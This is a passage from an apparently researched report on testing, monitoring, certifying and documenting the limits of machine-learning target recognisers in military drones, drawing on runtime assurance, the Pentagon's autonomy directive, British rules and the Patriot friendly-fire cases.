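The false alarms outnumber the correct warnings because in-domain images are much more common. At 20 images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate also means about one false alarm every second, which no operator would tolerate for long. A correct warning shows only that the image is out of domain, and the recogniser may still have identified the truck correctly.

The developer could require at least three flags in five consecutive images before the monitor warns anyone. If errors in successive images were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% and make about 95% of warnings correct. But successive images are nearly identical, so a patch of shade that causes one false alarm will probably cause five. The true share of correct warnings is between 27% and 95%, and the developer can determine it only from recorded flights.

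The share of warnings that are correct also changes with the place. If the enemy starts draping nets over vehicles and 30% of images are out of domain, 89% of the same monitor's warnings on single images are correct, with the same settings. A unit that has learned on quiet patrols to ignore the monitor would then be ignoring mostly correct warnings.

### Switching to a backup

A warning is useful only if something sensible follows it. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. While the instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021),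 in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the incident to introduce runtime assurance, which has four parts:

- The main controller flies the aircraft. In the F-16 it was the student, but it could be a learned pilot.
- The monitor predicts where the aircraft is heading.
- The backup is a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified, here a roll to level and a pull-up.
- The switching rule determines when the backup takes over and when it gives control back.

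Engineers do not have to verify the main controller to the same standard as the backup, because the backup is there to keep it within the limits. They can also replace the main controller without verifying the backup again, which suits a learned component that changes often. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further by replacing advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

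Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13. Part of its success comes from a design rule, given by Air Combat Command, that the system should activate only when it has to, since pilots would soon distrust one that took control during normal low flying.

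The switching rule must act before the aircraft reaches the limit, while the backup can still work. Suppose that the invented drone flies straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and that its backup is a level turn. The radius of the turn is

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ)

where *V* is the speed, *g* is 9.81 m/s² and φ is the bank angle. At 20 metres a second and a bank of 45°, *R* is about 41 metres. If the drone needs one second to react and bank, it covers another 20 metres, so the backup must take over at least 61 metres before the edge. At 30 metres a second, the distance doubles to 122 metres. A drone 80 metres inside the edge is therefore safe at the lower speed and already certain to cross at the higher one.

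An abrupt switch can disrupt the mission, so some designs blend the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, calculate a margin *h*, which shows how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the backup took over now, and use it to set a weight:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = exp(−β*h*)

At the limit, *h* is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup has full control. Far from the limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot notices nothing. The constant β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. With β = 1 and *h* = 1.2, λ is about 0.3. If the pilot commands no roll and the backup commands a roll of 30° a second, the aircraft rolls at 9° a second.

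The team flew this design on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human as the main controller. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force, sometimes by pulling hard on the stick. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude band but briefly exceeded the g-limit by a fraction of a g, because the controls respond with a short delay. The design's mathematical guarantee holds for a simplified aircraft, a single point flying without wind, so the flights were a necessary check. The tests did not measure how well the design restrains a machine-learning pilot, which might approach a limit in ways no test pilot would think of.

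Runtime assurance suits limits on motion because a program can calculate the distance to the ground or a boundary. The program cannot detect that a recogniser has missed a truck unless it has a better recogniser, which the drone should then use as its main one. The Department of Defense recommends runtime assurance for tests of autonomous systems, but says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. It also warns that monitoring uses computing power.

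### When stopping is not safe

The right response for Auto GCAS is easy to choose, because pulling up is almost always better than hitting the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe similar safe states for other machines. A ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. These states count as safe only if nobody is shooting at the machine.

In combat, a stationary vehicle is an easy target. Stopping a gun from defending a ship because the incoming missile looks unfamiliar may be the worst possible response. The invented drone's hazard analysis lists an attack on friendly troops by an undetected tank among the losses to prevent, so returning home also carries a risk.

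| Fallback for the invented drone | What it requires | How it can fail in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Abort an attack | Enough height and time to turn away | The drone is already too low, or the target escapes and attacks |
| Return to base | Enough battery and working navigation | The enemy follows the drone to the unit that launched it |
| Loiter | Spare battery and quiet airspace | The enemy shoots the drone down, or the link never comes back |
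| Hand over to the operator | A working link, a free operator and a usable picture | Jamming cuts the link, or glare blinds the operator as well |

Civilian designs usually respond to a passed limit by handing control to a human operator. This is the least dependable response in combat systems, because heavy jamming often both pushes the system past its limit and cuts its link to the operator. Even with a good link, the operator may be busy with three other drones.

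The sensible response to passing a limit changes during a mission. Suppose the link drops while the example drone is searching a road, with ten minutes of battery left and a six-minute flight home. It can circle for up to four minutes in case the link returns, then has to leave. A headwind that lengthens the flight home to eight minutes cuts the wait to two. If the link drops after the operator has designated a truck and the drone has begun its dive, the drone can still abort, but only while it is high enough to pull out. Below that height, the best remaining option may be to steer into empty ground, if the camera shows any.

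Some fallbacks stop only part of the task. The drone could keep flying and sending video but hide the recogniser's boxes, leaving the operator to search unaided. The Department of Defense calls this graceful degradation. It is probably the best response when the image monitor's reliability is in doubt, because a false alarm then removes the boxes for a few seconds instead of ending the patrol.

The enemy can also exploit any automatic fallback. If smoke on a road makes a drone turn back, the enemy can easily protect its convoys by burning tyres beside them. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces this risk but lets more errors go undetected. The right balance depends on the mission, so the developer should not decide it alone.

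### Limits on area, time and target type

Limits the commander set before launch still apply when nobody can reach the drone. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires a system to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask an operator before continuing. A drone whose link is jammed can't ask, so it must end the engagement when it reaches the limit.

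A time limit is the hardest for an enemy to defeat because it needs only an onboard clock, but it is easy to set too long. Suppose scouts report a road clear of civilians and the commander gives the drone a ten-minute limit. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 km in that time, so a family that was far out of the scouts' sight could be on the road before the limit expires.

An area limit depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, which gets worse without satellite navigation. If the invented drone's error grows by 2% of the distance flown, it may be 60 metres off after 3 km. It also needs 61 metres to turn at 20 metres a second, so it has to stay 121 metres inside the edge. In a permitted strip 300 metres wide, it could then safely fly in any direction only within the middle 58 metres. The planner has to allow for this before launch, or the drone will use up its battery turning back.

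The recogniser enforces any limit on target type, so a rule of "military trucks only" fails if the recogniser mistakes a farm truck for a military one. A second sensor that measures something different can help. A heat camera, for example, can help distinguish a running engine from a wooden decoy, although it cannot show who owns the truck. The limit is more reliable for targets that civilian objects rarely resemble, such as the air-defence radars that the Harpy attacks. For trucks, the commander gets more protection from limiting the system to a small area and a short time.

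### Learning that the limits have changed

Monitors and preset limits work within a single mission. Over weeks, the season changes, cameras wear out and the enemy adapts, so an operating envelope that was accurate in June may be wrong by August. Hodge and colleagues recommend that a system log evidence that contradicts its safety case, and that developers plan in advance how to respond to alerts: what to do immediately, how to judge the effect and how to correct the cause.

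For the invented drone, a useful log would cover ordinary passes as well as failures, and record the software version, the sensor readings, a sample of the images, every box and warning, and what the operator did next. But a loitering munition that hits its target destroys its log, and one that flies under jamming cannot transmit it. The surviving logs come mostly from missions with good links and no attack, so they tend to make conditions look easier than they are.

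A monitor can reveal a trend even if most of its individual warnings are wrong. On ordinary patrols, the invented monitor flags 6.7% of images. If nets spread until 30% of images are out of domain, it flags 30.5%. Suppose an analyst takes 100 images from well-separated places on each patrol. The monitor will normally flag about seven of them, and it would flag 15 or more by chance on fewer than one patrol in 200. A single patrol with 15 or more flags is therefore a good reason to look at the images. This way of detecting drift takes little effort, but it shows only that something has changed. The cause could be nets, early snow or a dirty lens.

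To learn whether the recogniser has got worse, someone has to compare its output with what was actually there. People can search a random sample of video for vehicles without seeing the recogniser's boxes. Operators will rarely report missed trucks, so a report that a convoy arrived unannounced on a road the drone had just searched is useful even without technical detail. An analyst can use the time and place to find the video and check whether the trucks were in view.

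Suppose the reviewers find 20 military vehicles under nets and the recogniser cued only eight of them. If it still met the 90% requirement under nets, a result this bad would occur less than once in a million samples. The army can remove camouflage nets from the envelope the same day without changing any software, but it loses 324 of the 972 combinations, a third of the domain. Because the drone may not be able to detect nets, the restriction has to be applied in planning. Where scouts report nets, commanders stop treating a screen without boxes as evidence that the road is empty.

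### Keeping up with an enemy who adapts

If an army stops using a recogniser in conditions where it performs poorly, the enemy can use those conditions to hide, so the army has to update the recogniser quickly. West, Keene and colleagues describe one such update in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, published in an Australian Army journal. They write that in mid-2022 Russian forces adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Soldiers sent new images to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model and issued a patch within days. West and colleagues report that the patch restored the drones' ability to find Russian positions, but they give no detection rates from before or after.

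West and colleagues admire the speed but worry about the method, because nobody was responsible for checking the quality of the patch, and units that each turn to their own volunteers can end up with different versions of the same software. They propose a specialist military unit that can produce, check and distribute an update within 24 to 72 hours. It would work within boundaries approved in advance, such as permitted types of model, and test each update in a simulation before installing it. The Australian forces already have a unit that updates the threat data on their aircraft in a similar way. The 24-to-72-hour timetable is a goal for AI models, because the forces don't yet have the unit or the procedure to meet it.

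Retraining may also achieve less than the proposal assumes. In another of its examples, US Marines got past a surveillance system in an exercise by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. West and colleagues write that the same tricks would have failed on later days if engineers had retrained the model on the first day's data. That is plausible for cardboard boxes, but the marines could have come up with new tricks the next day.

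How quickly an update must arrive depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. If the enemy changes its camouflage every seven days, and the invented army needs one day to notice and three to update its recogniser, the recogniser is out of date for four days in every seven. If noticing and updating take eight days, every update arrives after the enemy has changed its camouflage again. Noticing a day sooner helps as much as updating a day faster, and it probably costs less.

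A rushed update leaves little time to retest the model. In 72 hours at 100 passes a day, the hypothetical team can fly 300 passes, enough to test ten combinations of conditions at 29 passes each. The team should use them to test nets and the conditions that patrols will meet that week, and keep the old version on some drones until the new one has proved reliable. The army can also make it easier to withdraw approval for a condition than to restore it. A local commander could withdraw approval for netted vehicles after one morning of poor results, but restoring it would require 29 passes over netted vehicles without a miss.

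## Recording the limits and approving use within them

A commander can withdraw approval for vehicles under nets only if someone has recorded what the army approved. For that record, developers describe the data and the model, testers report what they measured, and safety engineers use both to argue that the system is fit for a stated use. A senior officer or official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

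### Data cards and model cards

A data card records who collected a set of training or test data, where, when and with which sensor, who labelled it, and which conditions it lacks. For the invented recogniser, the most useful entries would be that the camera crews filmed only dry roads and that 18 of the 150 pairs of conditions are missing. These entries can help a tester decide where to fly first, but they could also help an enemy decide where to hide trucks, so the full card may have to be secret. Operators might then get a version that lists the restrictions without the reasons for them.

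Developers usually write a model card to describe a model they have trained. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the format in 2019, wanted developers to report results separately for each relevant group instead of as one average. They were thinking mainly of groups of people, but for a weapon the groups would be vehicle types, backgrounds and kinds of light. A card covers only the model, so the invented recogniser's card could be entirely accurate and still omit that boxes appear too late when the computer overheats.

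The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit, but it does not prescribe either kind of card. A newer Pentagon instruction requires teams that use AI to help write software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test that software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction does not cover a recogniser inside a weapon, though a programme could easily keep the same record for one.

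### The test report

A test report should give the number of trials and successes in each condition, the software version, and whether the trials were live or simulated. It must also identify the trials the testers left out.

Suppose the invented team flies 100 passes on a hot day and ten end early because the drone overheats. The recogniser cues 85 of the 90 vehicles on the completed passes, which is 94%. If the team counts the ten aborted passes as misses, the rate is 85%. The first figure measures the recogniser alone, while the second also reflects the drone's overheating. Only the first meets the army's 90% requirement. The team should decide before the flights which figure the requirement refers to, and print the raw counts so that a reader can calculate the other.

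### One limit, written twice

The first draft of the invented model card warns of "reduced performance in poor weather". A planner can decide almost nothing from this, because it doesn't state how often the recogniser fails or what to do about it. The warning may also mislead operators. The recogniser's worst known failure is on wet roads under a low sun, which can occur on a fine morning after heavy dew. An operator who took the warning literally would trust the screen then, when it was least reliable.

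The test team rewrites the entry:

| Part of the entry | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Condition | Wet road, sun below 40°, drone between 150 and 290 metres |
| Measured rate | 40% of military vehicles cued at about 220 metres under a low sun (requirement: 90%) |
| Number of trials | 40 live passes, 16 vehicles cued |
| Model version | 1.0 |
| Required action | Search the video by eye. Do not report a road clear because no boxes appeared |

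The restriction is wider than the failure the team measured. In the same conditions, the recogniser cued 94 of 100 vehicles at both 150 and 290 metres, but nobody knows where between those altitudes it starts to fail. Live passes with the sun at 30° also fell short, so the team chose 40° as a provisional limit. A good entry records that the 40° limit is a judgement.

With this version, a planner can move the patrol to midday, or keep it at dawn and assign a second person to watch the video. The operator knows what to do without any statistics. The army's buyer can refuse to accept the recogniser for wet roads at dawn. Forty passes are a small sample, but they put the true rate at roughly 26% to 55%, so more passes are unlikely to show that version 1.0 meets the requirement.

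The version number matters as soon as the developer retrains the recogniser. When the team replayed the video, version 1.1 cued 36 of the same 40 vehicles, or 90%. That isn't enough to lift the restriction, because a recogniser with a true rate of 80% would cue 36 or more about 8% of the time.

### The assurance case

An assurance case connects these results to a decision. It consists of a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into parts, and evidence for each part. The claim for the invented drone might be that, on dry roads by day, the operator will get boxes for at least 90% of the military vehicles in view, each in time to check it.

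The argument depends on the recogniser cueing enough vehicles and on enough of the boxes appearing within four seconds. Suppose flight tests show that it cues 94% of vehicles and that 95% of those boxes appear in time. Both figures are above 90%, but the operator gets a timely box for only 0.94 × 0.95 = 89.3% of vehicles, so the claim fails. Readers could easily miss this if the two results were in separate test reports.

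For learned components, the University of York's method AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) divides the work into six stages:

1. Define the component's job, the system around it and the conditions of use.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Show that the data are suitable.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
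5. Verify the model on data that they did not use in training.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements inside the real system.

At each stage of AMLAS, engineers produce evidence and fit it into a template argument. To deal with the late boxes, they would turn "in time to check" into "at least seven images a second" in stage 2, then measure that rate on a hot drone in stage 6. AMLAS does not set pass marks, so someone still has to choose the 90% threshold. The airframe, weapon and radio also need separate safety arguments.

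An assurance case can also be persuasive and wrong. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades. A reviewer should ask what evidence would make the claim false and whether anyone has looked for it. For the invented drone, this could mean paying a second team to search for holes on dry roads.

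### Certifying one task

Task-based certification means approving a machine for a specific task in specific conditions, rather than for service in general. Armed forces also qualify people by task, so a soldier licensed to drive a truck is not automatically allowed to drive a tank.

The invented army could certify version 1.0 for searching dry roads by day for uncovered military vehicles, from 150 to 290 metres, with one operator to each drone. The test team draws 200 passes at random from the conditions for this task and decides in advance to allow up to 12 misses. A recogniser with a true miss rate of 10% would pass only about 3% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 4% about 94% of the time. At 100 passes a day, the flying takes two days, compared with about seven months to test 29 times every combination that includes a military vehicle.

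The saving comes partly from making a weaker claim. The 200 passes show average performance on the task, so the recogniser could still fail in a small part of it. They also measure only missed vehicles, so the army needs another test of how often the recogniser cues civilian trucks. Units will also be tempted to go beyond the limits of a narrow certificate. If it rains during the second week, the commander has to ground the drones, have people search by eye, or break the terms of the approval.

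### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's directive requires testing of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also confirm that a system with AI can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

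The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no percentage. It also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. Omitting fixed numbers is sensible for a policy that covers everything from ship defences to small drones, but it leaves each programme to set its own.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the system's design and the plan for using it account for the risk to non-targets, and that the testing plans are adequate. For the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment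 replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers then examine test results instead of plans, and verify that someone will monitor the system for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are several kinds of autonomous weapon, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The invented drone is exempt because it only cues an operator, but it still needs tests, a legal review and a document explaining the exemption. It would no longer be exempt if its developer added a mode in which it attacked any tank it found after losing its link, even if it kept its semi-autonomous mode.

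An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive does not quantify "substantially". If the officials approved the invented drone's new mode for "rural areas", its developer could argue that the approval covered a snowy field, whereas a list of the approved combinations from the developer's table would clearly exclude snow.

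The written limits also bind commanders, who must use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing, certification and approval. A vague entry such as "reduced performance in poor weather" weakens this duty, because almost any use is consistent with it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping such waivers when it revised the directive. The waiver covers only the senior review, and the duties to test and conduct a legal review are elsewhere in the directive. But under a waiver, the senior reviewers do not check whether the tests were adequate.

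It is hard to judge how well the review works because there is little public evidence that anyone has used it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said a new working group would assemble the papers for senior reviewers but would not make the decision. The quality of the decision therefore depends heavily on what those papers contain.

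The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo that is not binding in the way the directive is. The division that helps projects apply the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026.

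### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. As of early December, there were no public reports that the Pentagon had issued the update or missed the deadline. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

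A lack of public information is weak evidence either way. The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, but the changes became known only when Bloomberg reviewed the document in June. The new doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to NDTV's copy of Bloomberg's report. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

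The presidential memorandum gives few clues about what the update will change. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI systems rigorously. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied conditions, including those outside the intended operating conditions. Testers can't measure this unless the intended conditions are written down. The memorandum also gave the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI, but some of those methods may remain secret.

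### The British rules

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. They are broader than the US directive because they cover the ministry's development and use of AI in general. They would apply to a British version of the invented recogniser even though it only cues an operator. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists their five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

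Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal. Staff who work with AI must also be suitably qualified and understand how their systems behave and where they fail. A named officer is useful because people can ask that officer why a limit was missing from the record. The public can read the first part of the rules, but the second, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not available when AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources* described it, so outsiders could not see how officials rate a particular weapon.

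### Legal review and the international text

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon's directive also requires legal reviews, including for modifications.

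The phrase "in some or all circumstances" makes the recorded limits important to lawyers. A weapon that can't be directed at a military target is unlawful anywhere, but one that is accurate on an empty training range may be unlawful to use in a town. To assess an autonomous version of the invented drone, a lawyer would need to know how often it mistakes civilian trucks for military ones, and in which conditions, which the average detection rate would not show. A favourable review does not make every attack lawful, because the commander still has to judge the risk to civilians each time.

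Lawyers developed these reviews for weapons that change slowly, and they can't do a full review every week if the model is retrained that often. One solution is for them to approve a range of performance, such as a maximum rate of false cues for civilian trucks, and to review the weapon again only if a new version falls outside that range or someone wants to use it in new conditions.

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 its group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The non-binding text agreed in September 2026 also covers limits on targets, time and area. The 2023 wording contains no figures, and "when necessary"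 lets each state decide when a limit is needed. Limits of ten minutes and ten hours could both satisfy it, although a civilian car can travel 60 times as far in ten hours.

### The dispute over testing time

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants weapons to reach troops much faster. On 30 September 2026 he announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. It will use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to test autonomous systems and decide which to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). His main evidence is Ukraine. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports his argument that Ukraine shows the need for a system that maximises the ability to adapt, rather than for any one type of drone.

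There is a good argument for speed. A test result applies to the camouflage and jamming the enemy was using at the time, so a weapon that spends seven months in trials may enter service with accurate results about conditions that no longer exist. The Ukrainian volunteers' quick patch against Russian decoys is an example of what speed can achieve, though its measured effect is unpublished. The Pentagon's own figures measure deliveries. *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sent US Central Command more than 1,300 attack drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026, but does not report how well they worked.

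Ruben Gallego (2026), a US senator and Marine Corps veteran, argued against haste in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. He warned that weakening safeguards in an update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger and how it would prevent it.

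Gallego's letter identifies a risk but cites no incident or test data to show how large it is. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq show that the harm is real, but they are poor evidence about shortened tests because the Patriot had been in service for years. The uncrewed aircraft is better evidence for his side, because STPA found 50 more safety-critical issues in it after the mandatory reviews.

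An invented example shows what the two sides would have to measure. Ten drones a month attack a base whose present defences stop five. A new automatic gun would stop eight, but has a 2% chance each month of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Another three months of testing would reduce that chance to almost nothing. Waiting for the tests would let nine more drones through, while installing the gun now would carry about a 6% chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft during those three months. Many commanders would install it. But the 2% figure also has to be established by testing, and if the true figure were 20%, the chance of losing an aircraft over the three months would be about 49%.

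The Pentagon has already adopted part of this reasoning for weapons that shoot down drones. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September requires officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* also reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

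Much of the memo reduces waiting and repetition, not the tests themselves. One service cannot repeat another's safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the Pentagon statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. That is a sensible way to save time if the record is precise. For a learned component, the configuration has to include the model version, and officials should treat retraining as a material change until a comparison with the old version shows otherwise. Version 1.1 of the invented recogniser did better on wet roads under a low sun, but on the 960 replayed passes in other conditions it missed 20 vehicles that version 1.0 had found.

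Using combat as a test is more doubtful because many misses go unnoticed and many logs are lost, although it does expose weapons to a real enemy, which no range can fully imitate. An army that fields a weapon early could reduce this problem by approving it for one narrow task, sending back video from a random sample of flights, and setting an expiry date for the approval. The hypothetical army could start with its two-day certificate for dry roads and add wet roads once the weapon had passed a separate test on them.

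The new command is still at an early stage of planning, and Project Agincourt's leaders want it to start work by 1 October 2027. The near-term milestones listed by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, cover guidance, careers, legislation and the choice of a commander, but not test standards. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, though Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress. Giving the command its own test authority could get faults fixed sooner, but the commander under pressure to field drones quickly would also be in charge of the people who decide whether they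 are ready.

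## Telling operators what the system cannot be relied on to do

The invented army's first certificate allows units to use the recogniser over dry roads by day. If rain starts during a patrol, the operator has to notice and act on that limit while watching a video and checking each box in a few seconds, so a limit that appears only in a test report won't help.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so it has to change with the conditions. Over a dry road, the operator of the invented drone can let the recogniser's boxes guide a quick scan of the video. Over a wet road at dawn, where the recogniser misses most vehicles, the operator should search the whole video by eye.

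Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator might designate a civilian truck as a target because the recogniser drew a box around it, or report a road clear because no box appeared. The opposite error is disuse, where an operator sees two false boxes and ignores all later ones. An operator who trusts the recogniser equally everywhere will make one of these errors somewhere, because its reliability changes from road to road.

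A fictional case study by the European Defence Agency shows how many things an operator may have to weigh. A drone operator can steer the drone into a moving armoured carrier herself or let software finish the attack. Jamming may cut her link, but the carriers are kicking up dust that may interfere with the software, which also can't distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones. She has used this drone in the field only twice before. She switches the software on, loses the link several hundred metres out, and learns from a teammate that the carrier has stopped. She can learn very little from this one success about whether she chose well.

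The agency suggests giving the operator an estimate of the drone's chance of success in the current conditions. It also wants the operator to know what the drone does if it loses its target, since the drone might look for the same vehicle again or attack another one. The operator has to learn this before take-off.

| When | What the invented operator needs to know | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | Which roads and hours are outside the approval, and what the drone does if the link drops | Training, manual, mission plan and a card |
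| During the mission | The current mode, any limit the drone has just passed, and what to do about it | A short message on the screen |
| After an update | Which habits no longer suit the new version | A one-page notice and practice on recorded video |

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

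The military departments must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it with appropriate care. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy may do to it. When a weapon needs senior approval, the approving officials check before fielding that operators and commanders are using this training.

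The directive does not specify how to measure any of this, and "readily understandable" could mean that operators liked the screen or that they made fewer mistakes with it. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems says that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

Operators may not know which parts of a system use AI. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) calls this "hidden AI" and recommends contracts that require developers to disclose it. It also recommends placing operators with developers early in a programme, when design changes are cheapest.

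### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failure to explain a system's limits to operators involves the Patriot, a rule-based air defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

In the first case, in late March, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A radio system called identification friend or foe should have revealed the mistake, but it failed. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. According to Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the battery could not fire without human approval, and the operator accepted the classification and approved the launch.

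Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at any target the system has classified as a threat. One launcher fired an interceptor, which hit a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, believes that the interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the aircraft instead. The officer either did not know that the order amounted to permission to fire or forgot it under pressure.

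Testers already knew about the weakness behind the first shootdown. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that this information never reached operator training or procedures. Hawley leaves open whether users never heard about the problem or heard about it and did little. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the identification system's poor performance had shown up in many exercises. An Army briefing after the war described electronic identification as having "low reliability" and some air-defence skills as "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

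Patriot crews had learned to trust the system's software. The Defense Science Board considered that trust appropriate for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

In 11 engagements, US Patriot units engaged nine real missiles and hit two friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. As a share of all 41,000 flights, the two errors come to about 0.005%. A commander planning air routes might want the second figure, but a crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often a track that the system classifies as a missile really is one. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate that share precisely, and it could plausibly have been anywhere from about half to nearly all.

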